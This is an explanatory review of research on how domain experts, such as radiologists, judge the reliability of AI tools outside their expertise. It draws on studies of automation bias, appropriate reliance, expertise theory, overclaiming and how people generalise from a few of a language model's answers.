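# Why domain experts misjudge the reliability of tools outside their expertise

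## Judging a case and judging a tool

Experts in many fields now work with computer programs that give their own answers to the questions the experts are judging. A radiologist may check a CT scan of a patient's head for fresh bleeding while a program highlights suspect regions and displays a probability that blood is present. The radiologist has little time, and a missed bleed delays treatment, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary procedure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to lay out how people can supervise AI systems. Its scheme separates the diagnostic task from the AI system, which has its own properties and ways of failing.

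A radiologist using a program that detects blood in scans has to judge both whether a scan shows blood and how often the program is right on scans like it. Years of reading scans prepare the radiologist for the first judgement, but it is much less clear whether they help with the second. The same doubt arises for pilots, judges, engineers and anyone else whose skill predates the tool they use.

A tool can lie outside an expert's expertise even when it works on the expert's own subject, because the expert may not know how it produces its output or what errors result. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from CT images and highlights an artefact outside the lung as its grounds. A radiologist who sees the highlight will know that something is wrong, but without it the diagnosis would look like any other.

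### Terms

Domain expertise is proven skill at the problems of one field, such as reading X-rays or flying airliners. Tool knowledge is knowing what a tool's errors look like and how reliable the tool is, meaning how often it is right, both overall and on each kind of case.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents a user's knowledge of a tool as a mental model m: x → {T, F}, which marks each input x as T if the user trusts the AI to solve it correctly and F if not. A user with a perfect model would know exactly when to accept an output. Real users build their models from limited contact with the system, and a single update can make those models obsolete by changing which inputs the system gets right. A radiologist's domain expertise has no comparable weakness, because a software update does not change anatomy.

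A failure mode is a specific way a tool goes wrong, along with the conditions that cause it. One example comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of a program that searches brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. In one of the study's sample cases, the program marked an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small branch leaves the artery, as an aneurysm. A specialist can use domain expertise to tell the two apart on the screen, but needs knowledge of the tool to expect this error and look harder at any mark where a small branch leaves an artery.

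Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they, or the tool they are judging, are right. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, measured it by subtracting accuracy from confidence. They asked 201 online volunteers to identify plants and animals in pictures, first alone and then with ranked suggestions from an AI. Alone, the volunteers were on average 43% confident and 36% correct, so they were overconfident by seven percentage points. With the suggestions, they were 57% confident and 54% correct, which reduced the gap to three points.

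Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, assess trust in a machine by its resolution and functional specificity as well as its calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes with the machine's actual capability, and functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. A radiologist whose trust in a program is correct on average but has low specificity will trust it just as much on the scans it reads less accurately.

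Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it if there is no time to switch it on. Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or discounting the output when it is right.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka calls the two kinds of error it produces commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by treating a highlighted region as blood without checking it, and an error of omission by overlooking a bleed because the program didn't mark it.

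### The four outcomes

A tool's output is right or wrong, and the expert accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Justified acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts the definition that reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

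Counting the outcomes is harder than it looks from the table. If the radiologist has already seen the bleed and the program marks it too, we can't infer anything about reliance from their agreement, because the radiologist would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore starts from the user's first answer and counts over-reliance only where the user was right, received wrong advice and switched. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) likewise considers only cases where the AI's recommendation y^AI differs from the human's own answer y^H. It defines the level of reliance as γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H], the probability that the final decision a matches the AI's recommendation in those cases.

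*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and other matters. Some of the participants were medical specialists and many were lay people. The AI was right 77% of the time, and it disagreed with the person's own answer in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and 20% of the time if it was wrong and their own answer was correct.

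Berger and colleagues interpret these rates using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, d′ measures the ability to distinguish right advice from wrong, and c measures the general readiness to accept advice. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all has a d′ of zero, and people who tend to refuse advice have a positive c. By the standard formulas, acceptance rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. A person with that d′ who saw one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So people in these datasets were both reluctant to take advice and poor at telling right advice from wrong. Persuading them to trust the AI more would have changed c but not d′.

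### Why average trust is not enough

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same acceptance rate is compatible with very different accuracy in the final decisions. Suppose an AI is right in two cases out of three and people follow it in two cases out of three. If they override it exactly where it is wrong, every final decision is correct, but if they override it only where it is right, just a third are.

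People can also underestimate a tool's average accuracy and still follow it when it is wrong. Skitka gave undergraduates, not pilots, a simulated flight task in which half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. The aid's directives were 94% accurate, but the students estimated about 82%. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives that Skitka had planted to see whether they would catch them.

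In an invented example, a tool gives answers on 100 cases, 80 ordinary and 20 unusual. It is right on 76 of the ordinary cases and 14 of the unusual ones, for a total of 90. An expert working alone is right on 85% of each kind. The expert can tell the two kinds apart and can choose, for each kind, whether to accept the tool's answer or use their own judgement.

| Expert's policy | Right on 80 ordinary cases | Right on 20 unusual cases | Total right |
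|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement throughout | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Accept the tool throughout | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Accept on ordinary cases, own judgement on unusual ones | 76 | 17 | 93 |
| Own judgement on ordinary cases, accept on unusual ones | 68 | 14 | 82 |

An expert who knows only the average scores, 90 for the tool and 85 for themselves, can do no better than accept all of the tool's answers and score 90. Fok and Weld argue more generally that a policy based only on past overall performance cannot beat both the human and the AI. The three extra correct answers come from knowing where the tool is weak.

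In the bottom row, the expert gets 82 right, worse than either the tool or the expert alone, despite knowing the tool's average exactly. Many people handle routine work themselves and ask for a second opinion when something looks odd, which is usually sensible with a senior colleague. But here the expert relies on the tool for exactly the cases where it is worst. The expert can't see this from their own results, because they do equally well on routine and odd cases. Uneven performance like the tool's is common enough in AI systems to have a name, the jagged frontier.

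The loss in the bottom row has two parts. This expert accepts the tool on 20 cases. If those had been ordinary cases, the total would have been 87. The actual total is 82, which is 11 correct answers fewer than the best policy's 93. Six of those are lost because the expert accepts too seldom, and five because the expert accepts on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues make the same division, though they count only disagreements, and call the two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss. They applied it to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. The participants did accept too much advice, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

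### What counts as misjudging a tool

One bad outcome does not prove a misjudgement. An expert who follows even the best policy in the example accepts four wrong answers on ordinary cases, but has still judged the tool as well as the available information allows. Fok and Weld make this argument with two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same favourable prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the lender's trust was appropriate for one loan and inappropriate for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy by whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, given what could be known at the time.

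By that standard, an expert misjudges a tool if they clearly overestimate or underestimate how often it is right on some recognisable kind of case, or if its record does not support their pattern of accepting and rejecting its outputs. The expert with 82 correct answers misjudges the tool in both ways if they also believe it is 90% reliable on unusual cases. This does not imply blame, because the expert may never have seen the tool's track record, meaning its checked results on similar past cases. When errors differ in seriousness, as a missed bleed and a false alarm do, the calculation must weight each error by its seriousness, but the reasoning is the same.

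Showing that an expert has misjudged a tool requires measuring the tool's accuracy on each kind of case, the expert's accuracy without the tool, and what the expert believes and does when the two disagree. Few studies collect such data. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found only five that measured the clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

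### Three possibilities

Domain expertise might protect people from accepting a tool's wrong outputs. An expert may recognise a wrong output on sight, or may have learned through long use when the tool tends to fail. Fok and Weld mention photographers, who know that a camera's automatic exposure tends to go wrong in snow and override it there. If expertise protects in this way, experts should accept fewer wrong outputs than novices without also rejecting more correct ones.

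Experts might instead solve more cases than novices on their own but be no better at telling the tool's good outputs from its bad ones.

Domain expertise might instead make people worse at judging a tool. Confidence earned in the field could lead experts to form confident but mistaken beliefs about the tool, or to dismiss correct advice that a novice would have taken.

Judging a case and judging a tool are easy to confuse. An expert who rejects all of a tool's advice never over-relies on it, and a study that tests only wrong advice would count that as protection. The size of the benefit from a tool doesn't show how well someone judges it either, because people who already do well have less to gain. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found that AI help improved experts and non-experts about equally, six found a larger gain for non-experts, and two found a larger gain for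 experts. Of the ten studies that looked at what clinicians did with the advice, five found that experts followed it less often and five found no clear pattern. Following it less often could be protective or harmful, depending on which advice the experts rejected.

Evidence closer to the question is thinner. Two studies in the review found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions sharply lowered the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how high and low performers used advice, but the study ranked people by their unaided accuracy on the task, and many were not professionals. Jackson and colleagues suggest that trust may be appropriate across a group but not in individual members. More experienced clinicians, who usually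 have less to gain from an AI, trusted it less, but individual clinicians often could not tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

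## What theories of expertise predict

Psychologists explain much of expert skill as recognition. With practice, an expert learns to recognize patterns in a case and recall what usually follows from them. On this account, years of reading scans will help a radiologist judge a program only if the program's mistakes follow patterns the radiologist has learned to recognize.

### Skill as stored patterns

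The best-known evidence comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player had five seconds to look at a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces, and then rebuilt it from memory. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the differences disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon reasoned that a master sees a position as a handful of familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks.

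Three players is a tiny sample, and later work has qualified the result. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) gathered 45 studies from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered shuffled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the studies with enough data, expertise correlated with recall at 0.41, which fell to 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Sala and Gobet's explanation is that even a shuffled board contains a few familiar chunks by chance, and experts know more chunks.

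Nobody in these experiments judged a tool, but the theory suggests what to expect. A radiologist has stored patterns of anatomy and disease. If a program highlights an artefact outside the lung, the radiologist should notice, because that breaks one of the patterns. But if the program does badly on images from one make of scanner, for reasons not visible in the anatomy, the radiologist is closer to a chess master looking at a shuffled board and should lose most of their advantage over a novice.

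### When experience produces skill

Long experience produces real skill in some occupations but mostly confidence in others. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that skill depends on the task as well as the person. As Kahneman and Klein (2009) summarise it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, his review found skill among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. The skilled groups tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice, good feedback and material that stayed the same while they studied it.

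Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein its successes in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, signs that reliably go with particular outcomes. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set similar conditions and add that expertise should show in superior performance that the expert can reproduce.

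Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, some not yet described in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Experts in Philip Tetlock's study did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they think is impossible.

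Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected the patients himself. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked." A hospital could create one if it recorded the readings doctors made with a diagnostic program's help as final diagnoses, then checked the program against those records.

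Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. They also think people cannot sense where their skill stops, because mistaken intuitions come to mind in the same way as sound ones. If they are right, a radiologist could be excellent at reading scans and poor at judging a program that reads them, and feel equally sure about both.

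Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), who build automated systems for grading AI answers, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same theory in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They argue that fields such as medical diagnosis and legal reasoning may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which would make experts in those fields well placed to evaluate AI answers. A clinician can tell whether an answer gets the urgency of a case right, while a lay reader might notice only its tone. This is a good argument that experts can judge a single answer, but it gives little reason to think they can predict how often the next hundred will be wrong, or on which cases. Goldfarb and colleagues treat domain knowledge as necessary but insufficient, and give their experts practice cases before they grade.

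### Learning a tool by using it

Both conditions are hard to meet when people are learning to judge a tool. The tool's errors may follow a pattern, but one that depends on features the user never sees or has no reason to watch. Feedback is often missing. If a program and a radiologist both miss a small bleed, the patient may recover without anyone finding out. Each update can also make some of what the user has learned out of date.

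A simple calculation shows how much the missing feedback matters. Suppose a tool is wrong with probability p on each use, and its user notices a share d of the wrong outputs. The chance of noticing an error on any one use is then pd, and the chance of noticing none in n independent uses is

(1 − pd)^n.

If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, a user who notices every error has a 12% chance of seeing no errors in 20 uses. For a user who notices half of them, the chance is 36%.

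The formula also gives a 95% upper bound on p after a clean run. This bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. For 20 uses, setting (1 − pd)^20 equal to 0.05 gives a pd of about 0.14. The tool could therefore be wrong up to about 14% of the time if the user notices every error, and up to about 28% if the user notices half.

| Uses with no noticed error | Upper bound on p if the user notices every error | If the user notices half | If the user notices a quarter |
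|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% | 56% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Real use is usually less informative than the table suggests. Twenty similar patients in a row are not 20 independent tests, and a new version of the tool can make most of the earlier results irrelevant. The bounds also apply to the average error rate across all cases, and the rate for unusual cases can be higher. Suppose one case in five is unusual and the tool is wrong on 30% of those. Twenty uses would include about four unusual cases, and even a user who notices every error has a 24% chance of seeing the tool get all four right. Four unusual cases with no noticed errors give an upper bound of 53% on the error rate for such cases if the user notices every error, and no upper bound if the user notices only half.

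Domain expertise should help here by raising d, the share of errors a user notices. After 20 uses with no noticed error, a specialist who would notice 90% of errors can put the upper bound on the tool's error rate at about 15%, while a lay user who would notice 30% can put it at about 46%. But to benefit, the specialist has to know roughly what d is. A specialist who expects to notice every error but would notice only half will put the bound at 14% when it is 28%.

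Experts can also underrate a tool by counting its correct answers as errors. Without an outside check, the natural way to score a tool is to compare its answers with one's own. If an expert is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions, a tool is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 22% of the questions, and the tool will be right in more than half of those disagreements. An expert who counts every disagreement as the tool's error will estimate its accuracy at 78%. Poor feedback can therefore make an expert's estimate too high when errors go unnoticed, or too low when the expert wrongly corrects a tool that is more accurate than they are.

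### Whether skill carries over

An expert who has had little feedback on a tool may still know something useful from other experience. A radiologist knows that a blood test can work well in one group of patients and badly in another, and the same is true of diagnostic programs. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying old learning in a new setting. In the classic experiments on transfer, people often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it.

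Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some of the students had first memorised a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once. When Gick and Holyoak told these students that one of the stories they had read might give them a hint, 11 of 12 found the solution. Far fewer did without the hint. Pedone (2001) summarised such experiments: about 10% of people solve the problem without the story, about 30% solve it after reading the story, and roughly another 50% succeed once told to use it.

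If experts behave like these students, a radiologist may not think of the blood test when looking at a program's output, and a short reminder could help a lot. But the experiments also suggest that an analogy can mislead. In one, students first had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 suggested sending the soldiers down one road in successive groups. Ten of those 24 then proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21 students. Spreading the treatment out does not work, because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every proposal that came to mind, so they did not establish whether the students thought this one would work.

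Researchers have disputed for a century how far skills carry over from one setting to another. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, attribute the dispute partly to researchers comparing unlike cases, and set out nine dimensions along which transfer can differ. These include what a person carries over, such as a fixed procedure or a general principle, and how far apart the two settings are in subject, place, time or purpose. A radiologist who judges a scan-reading program works in the same room, with the same images and purpose, but the subject changes from anatomy to the behaviour of software. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions but no evidence either way for many of the most important ones, so their scheme gives no firm prediction for this case.

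There is less support for the idea that demanding work improves judgement in general. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) pooled 14 meta-analyses of training in working memory, video games, music, chess and exercise games, with almost 22,000 participants. People improved at tasks similar to the ones they had practised, but the gain on very different tasks was zero once Gobet and Sala adjusted for placebo effects and unpublished results. Most participants were not professionals, and a training course is much shorter than a career, so the finding is only weak evidence about experts. Still, it gives no reason to think that a good radiologist will judge software well just because they have practised making hard judgements.

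Some experts may do better than this suggests. Hatano and Inagaki (1984), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, distinguish routine experts, who are fast and accurate on familiar kinds of problems, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their methods work and can change them when conditions change. They think people are more likely to become adaptive experts when their work varies, when they can experiment without immediate pressure for results, and when those around them value understanding. If a program marks an infundibulum as an aneurysm, a routine expert might delete the mark and move on, while an adaptive expert would wonder what caused the error and where else it might happen.

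Routine and adaptive experts can have equally long careers and equally good results on ordinary cases. If the distinction holds, researchers who sort experts by years of experience will mix the two groups, and could find no benefit from expertise even when some experts benefited a good deal. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure adaptiveness separately, for example by how well experts explain an unfamiliar failure, and then see whether it predicts how well they judge a new tool.

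### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts in one field who pass judgement in another, where they lack the evidence or the skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist and Nobel laureate who promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Ballantyne points out that many questions belong to more than one field. One such question is how often a scan-reading program is wrong. Answering it takes radiology to identify the errors, and statistics and some knowledge of the software to estimate how often they will recur.

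A radiologist who answers the whole question alone is therefore trespassing on part of it. Ballantyne accepts that a trespasser's skills might transfer to the new field, but he thinks the trespasser needs good evidence that they do. The research on transfer suggests that feeling competent is poor evidence. Someone who lacks a field's skills may also be unable to tell that they are judging badly. Ballantyne recommends more modesty and more work with people from the other field, which for a radiologist could mean asking a statistician to design the check.

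In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a lay person can choose between experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people say about them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, but a doctor judging an unfamiliar program is in much the same position. The program's explanation of its output may sound convincing without being true. A second program's agreement adds little if both learned from the same scans, just as Goldman argues that followers who repeat whatever a guru says add no evidence that the guru is right. A regulator's approval and the seller's financial interest can both be informative, but neither shows how well the program works on this hospital's patients.

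Goldman puts most hope in the track record, because a lay person can sometimes check a claim without understanding how anyone arrived at it. Anyone can check a predicted eclipse by looking at the sky on the day, even if they couldn't have calculated the date. A doctor can likewise compare a program's output with a later scan or the findings of an operation without knowing how the program works. Domain experts can check many more of a tool's outputs than lay people can, but the record has to come from systematic checking. If a hospital verifies every output in a sample, including those that looked fine, nearly every error is caught (d is close to one), and 300 cases without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at 1%. A doctor's memory of 300 uneventful uses is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

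### The claim that experts do worse than novices

The theories discussed so far suggest that experts' advantage shrinks as they move away from familiar problems. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, goes much further and claims that experts do worse than novices at the edge of their field. In Mars's account, a problem from outside the field looks like one from inside it, so the expert recognises a familiar pattern and feels no doubt. Careful thought doesn't help, because the expert reasons with concepts from the home field and builds a better case for the wrong answer. Novices don't recognise a familiar pattern, so they are more cautious and may avoid the mistake.

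Mars predicts that the effect is strongest when the two fields share vocabulary, when other people press for an immediate answer, and when feedback is slow or unclear. All three conditions can apply to a doctor using a new program. If the program reports 95% confidence, the doctor may treat the figure as if it came from a trusted colleague, although it may be a raw score that bears little relation to how often the program is right.

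The paper reports no new data, and most of the evidence it cites does not establish the claim. Mars cites Tetlock's forecasters, but according to Kahneman and Klein, they did as well as the newspaper readers, not worse. The main case study is the 2008 financial crisis, in which analysts trained in physics and mathematics relied on models that failed in markets. Nobody gave novices the same task, so the case does not show whether novices would have done better. Mars also notes that surgeons recommend surgery more often than internists recommend conservative treatment for identical cases. This difference does not show that either group is less accurate than a novice would be.

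Klein's observations count against the claim as a general rule. He found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and that good diagnosticians notice when a case fits no familiar category. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* makes a milder prediction than Mars's. It holds that experts' lead over novices is largest on moderately structured problems and smallest on very structured or very unstructured ones. If so, the lead would shrink at the extremes but not become a deficit.

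The best support comes from a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, which Mars cites. Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Those with more expertise predicted less accurately. They underestimated the difficulty, and techniques meant to correct this bias helped them little. The result should be taken seriously because predicting how someone else will perform is closer to judging a tool than forecasting or trading is. But the experts were judging human beginners, and had presumably forgotten the difficulties beginners face. The study doesn't show whether experts would misjudge a machine in the same way.

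To test Mars's claim directly, researchers could give proven specialists and novices the same information about a tool and ask them which of its outputs to accept. Some outputs would contain errors that the specialists' training should reveal. Others would look familiar to a specialist but be right or wrong for reasons specific to the software. Suppose specialists judged 90% of the first kind correctly and novices 70%. If specialists then scored 55% on the second kind and novices 65%, and the gap was too large to be chance, the result would show the reversal Mars predicts. If specialists scored 68% and novices 65%, the claim would fail for that task, even though specialists' accuracy had fallen by 22 points and novices' by only five.

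Specialists differ from novices in age, confidence and much else, so showing that expertise caused a reversal would take one more step. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to train in the field or in something unrelated, and then give both groups the tool. Before seeing any results, they would also need to decide which outputs only look familiar. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain away every success by the specialists as a case that must have been inside their field after all.

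## Laboratory studies of overclaiming and of beliefs about AI

Experts who judge a tool need to notice where their knowledge of it stops. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge by asking people about things that do not exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) use "overclaiming" to mean claiming to know an invented term, and ask whether people who feel expert do it more.

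### Feeling expert and being expert

The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes experiments by Atir and colleagues. In one, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "home equity", and the researchers had made up the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge. The same pattern appeared in biology, literature, philosophy and geography. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that the series had five studies and 570 participants.

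People might have been showing off, so Atir and colleagues warned 49 participants that some terms would be fake. The warning made people more cautious in general, but those who rated their own knowledge highly still claimed to know more of the fake terms than others did.

The last study tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. Participants took an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz made participants think they knew more about geography, and they were more likely than the others to claim they knew of nonexistent places, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

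The 2015 studies mainly measured how expert people felt, although Fradera's title attributes the overclaiming to experts. The same three researchers separated feeling expert from being knowledgeable in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), which pooled 17 of their studies. People who knew more about a topic overclaimed modestly less, while people who felt more expert overclaimed more. A long career in radiology presumably increases both knowledge and the feeling of expertise, so these results do not predict which way an experienced radiologist would err.

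A little training may increase overclaiming. Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, found that students overclaimed more after an introductory finance class than after a control class. A doctor who has taken one short course on AI may be in a similar position, with new vocabulary and little practice.

Claiming to know a fake term is only indirect evidence of how someone would judge a tool. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, but warned that overclaiming and overconfidence may be different things with a common cause. Two experiments summarised by Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, are more relevant. In the first, with 249 participants, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.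 In the second, Fernandes and colleagues had people solve law-school reasoning problems with a language model. Their scores rose by about three points, but they overestimated those scores by about four. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, but this difference shrank or disappeared when people used AI, so the stronger performers lost much of their usual advantage in judging how well they had done.

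### Explaining a field and predicting beginners

Experts can also overrate how well they understand their own subject. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. Expertise raised people's confidence, but writing the explanations exposed gaps they had not expected. People with more education judged their understanding accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated it on topics from the field they had studied in depth. Fisher and Keil think these people had forgotten much of the detail without realising it.

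Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes this illusion. So some of the lost confidence may come from the general experience of struggling to explain something, and not from gaps in knowledge of the particular topic.

In Hinds's 1999 study, people with more experience made worse predictions of how long novices would need for a task that was still unfamiliar to many people at the time. According to OpenSesame, a training company, the novices had never used a mobile phone and had to learn to save and delete voicemail messages.

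*The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) tested a common explanation for such poor predictions, that experts cannot set aside what they know. People studied facts and then estimated what novices would know. Studying made their estimates worse, but they relied less on their own experience as they learned, and reducing that reliance further did not help. The study concluded that they lacked good cues to what others knew. If the same is true of experts judging a tool, urging them to be humble will achieve little, and information about where the tool fails will help more.

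A single study finding that experience harms judgement should also be treated with caution. Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at drawing the water surface in a tilted glass. Tenney and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 407 adults in Germany and found only a small difference that could have been due to chance. The original study had less than a 33% chance of detecting a difference that small. The new result does not directly undermine the findings of Hinds or of Fisher and Keil, who studied different tasks.

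### Generalising from a few answers

Someone who tries out an AI sees a few of its answers and has to guess how it will do on everything else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use for this the human generalization function. For a model f and a question x, they write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer correctly. After the person sees the model's response to another question x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The effect of seeing that one answer is the difference:

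Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to measure how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants rated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then rated the first again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, covering school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's rating. An answer about physics, for example, might affect what people expect in mathematics but not in Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a program to pick pairs likely to change beliefs, and collected 18,972 examples this way. Because of this selection, the dataset is a good record of how people generalise but overstates how often they do so.

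A program could predict people's inferences from the text of the questions, but those inferences were not always right. Vafa and colleagues show how wrong inferences can make a better model worse in use. In their example, model A answers only arithmetic questions correctly. Model B answers arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user who tries both correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are as follows.

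| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | not used | 100 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | not used | 100 right |
| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 67% |

B's average accuracy is lower because the user trusts it with questions it cannot answer. It still gives 200 right answers to A's 100, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer adds 1, each wrong answer subtracts c, and unasked questions count for nothing, B is worth 200 − 100c and A is worth 100. B is the worse choice if c is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

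Vafa and colleagues also prove a general version. If two models each get some questions right and some wrong, and the first is right on every question the second is right on, there is always a way to choose questions for each that gives the first a lower average accuracy. The proof does not show how often people choose questions that way, so they compared real models using their survey-based predictions of people's beliefs. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes had serious consequences, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because people became overconfident after a few good answers.

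The user in the calculus example wrongly assumes that an AI's abilities build on each other as a student's do. A mathematics teacher might make this mistake more readily, because teachers know better than most people the order in which students learn. The teacher could also catch it more easily, by asking a few single-variable questions and recognising the wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues did not compare teachers with anyone else, so their data do not show which effect would be larger.

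People also seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more even than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 paid online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another person or an AI. Those who never saw the actual scores estimated, on average, that the AI scored 3.0 points higher than they did and that other people scored only 0.8 points higher. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one kind of problem to another. If people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, a good score in art history will make them overestimate its ability in mathematics.

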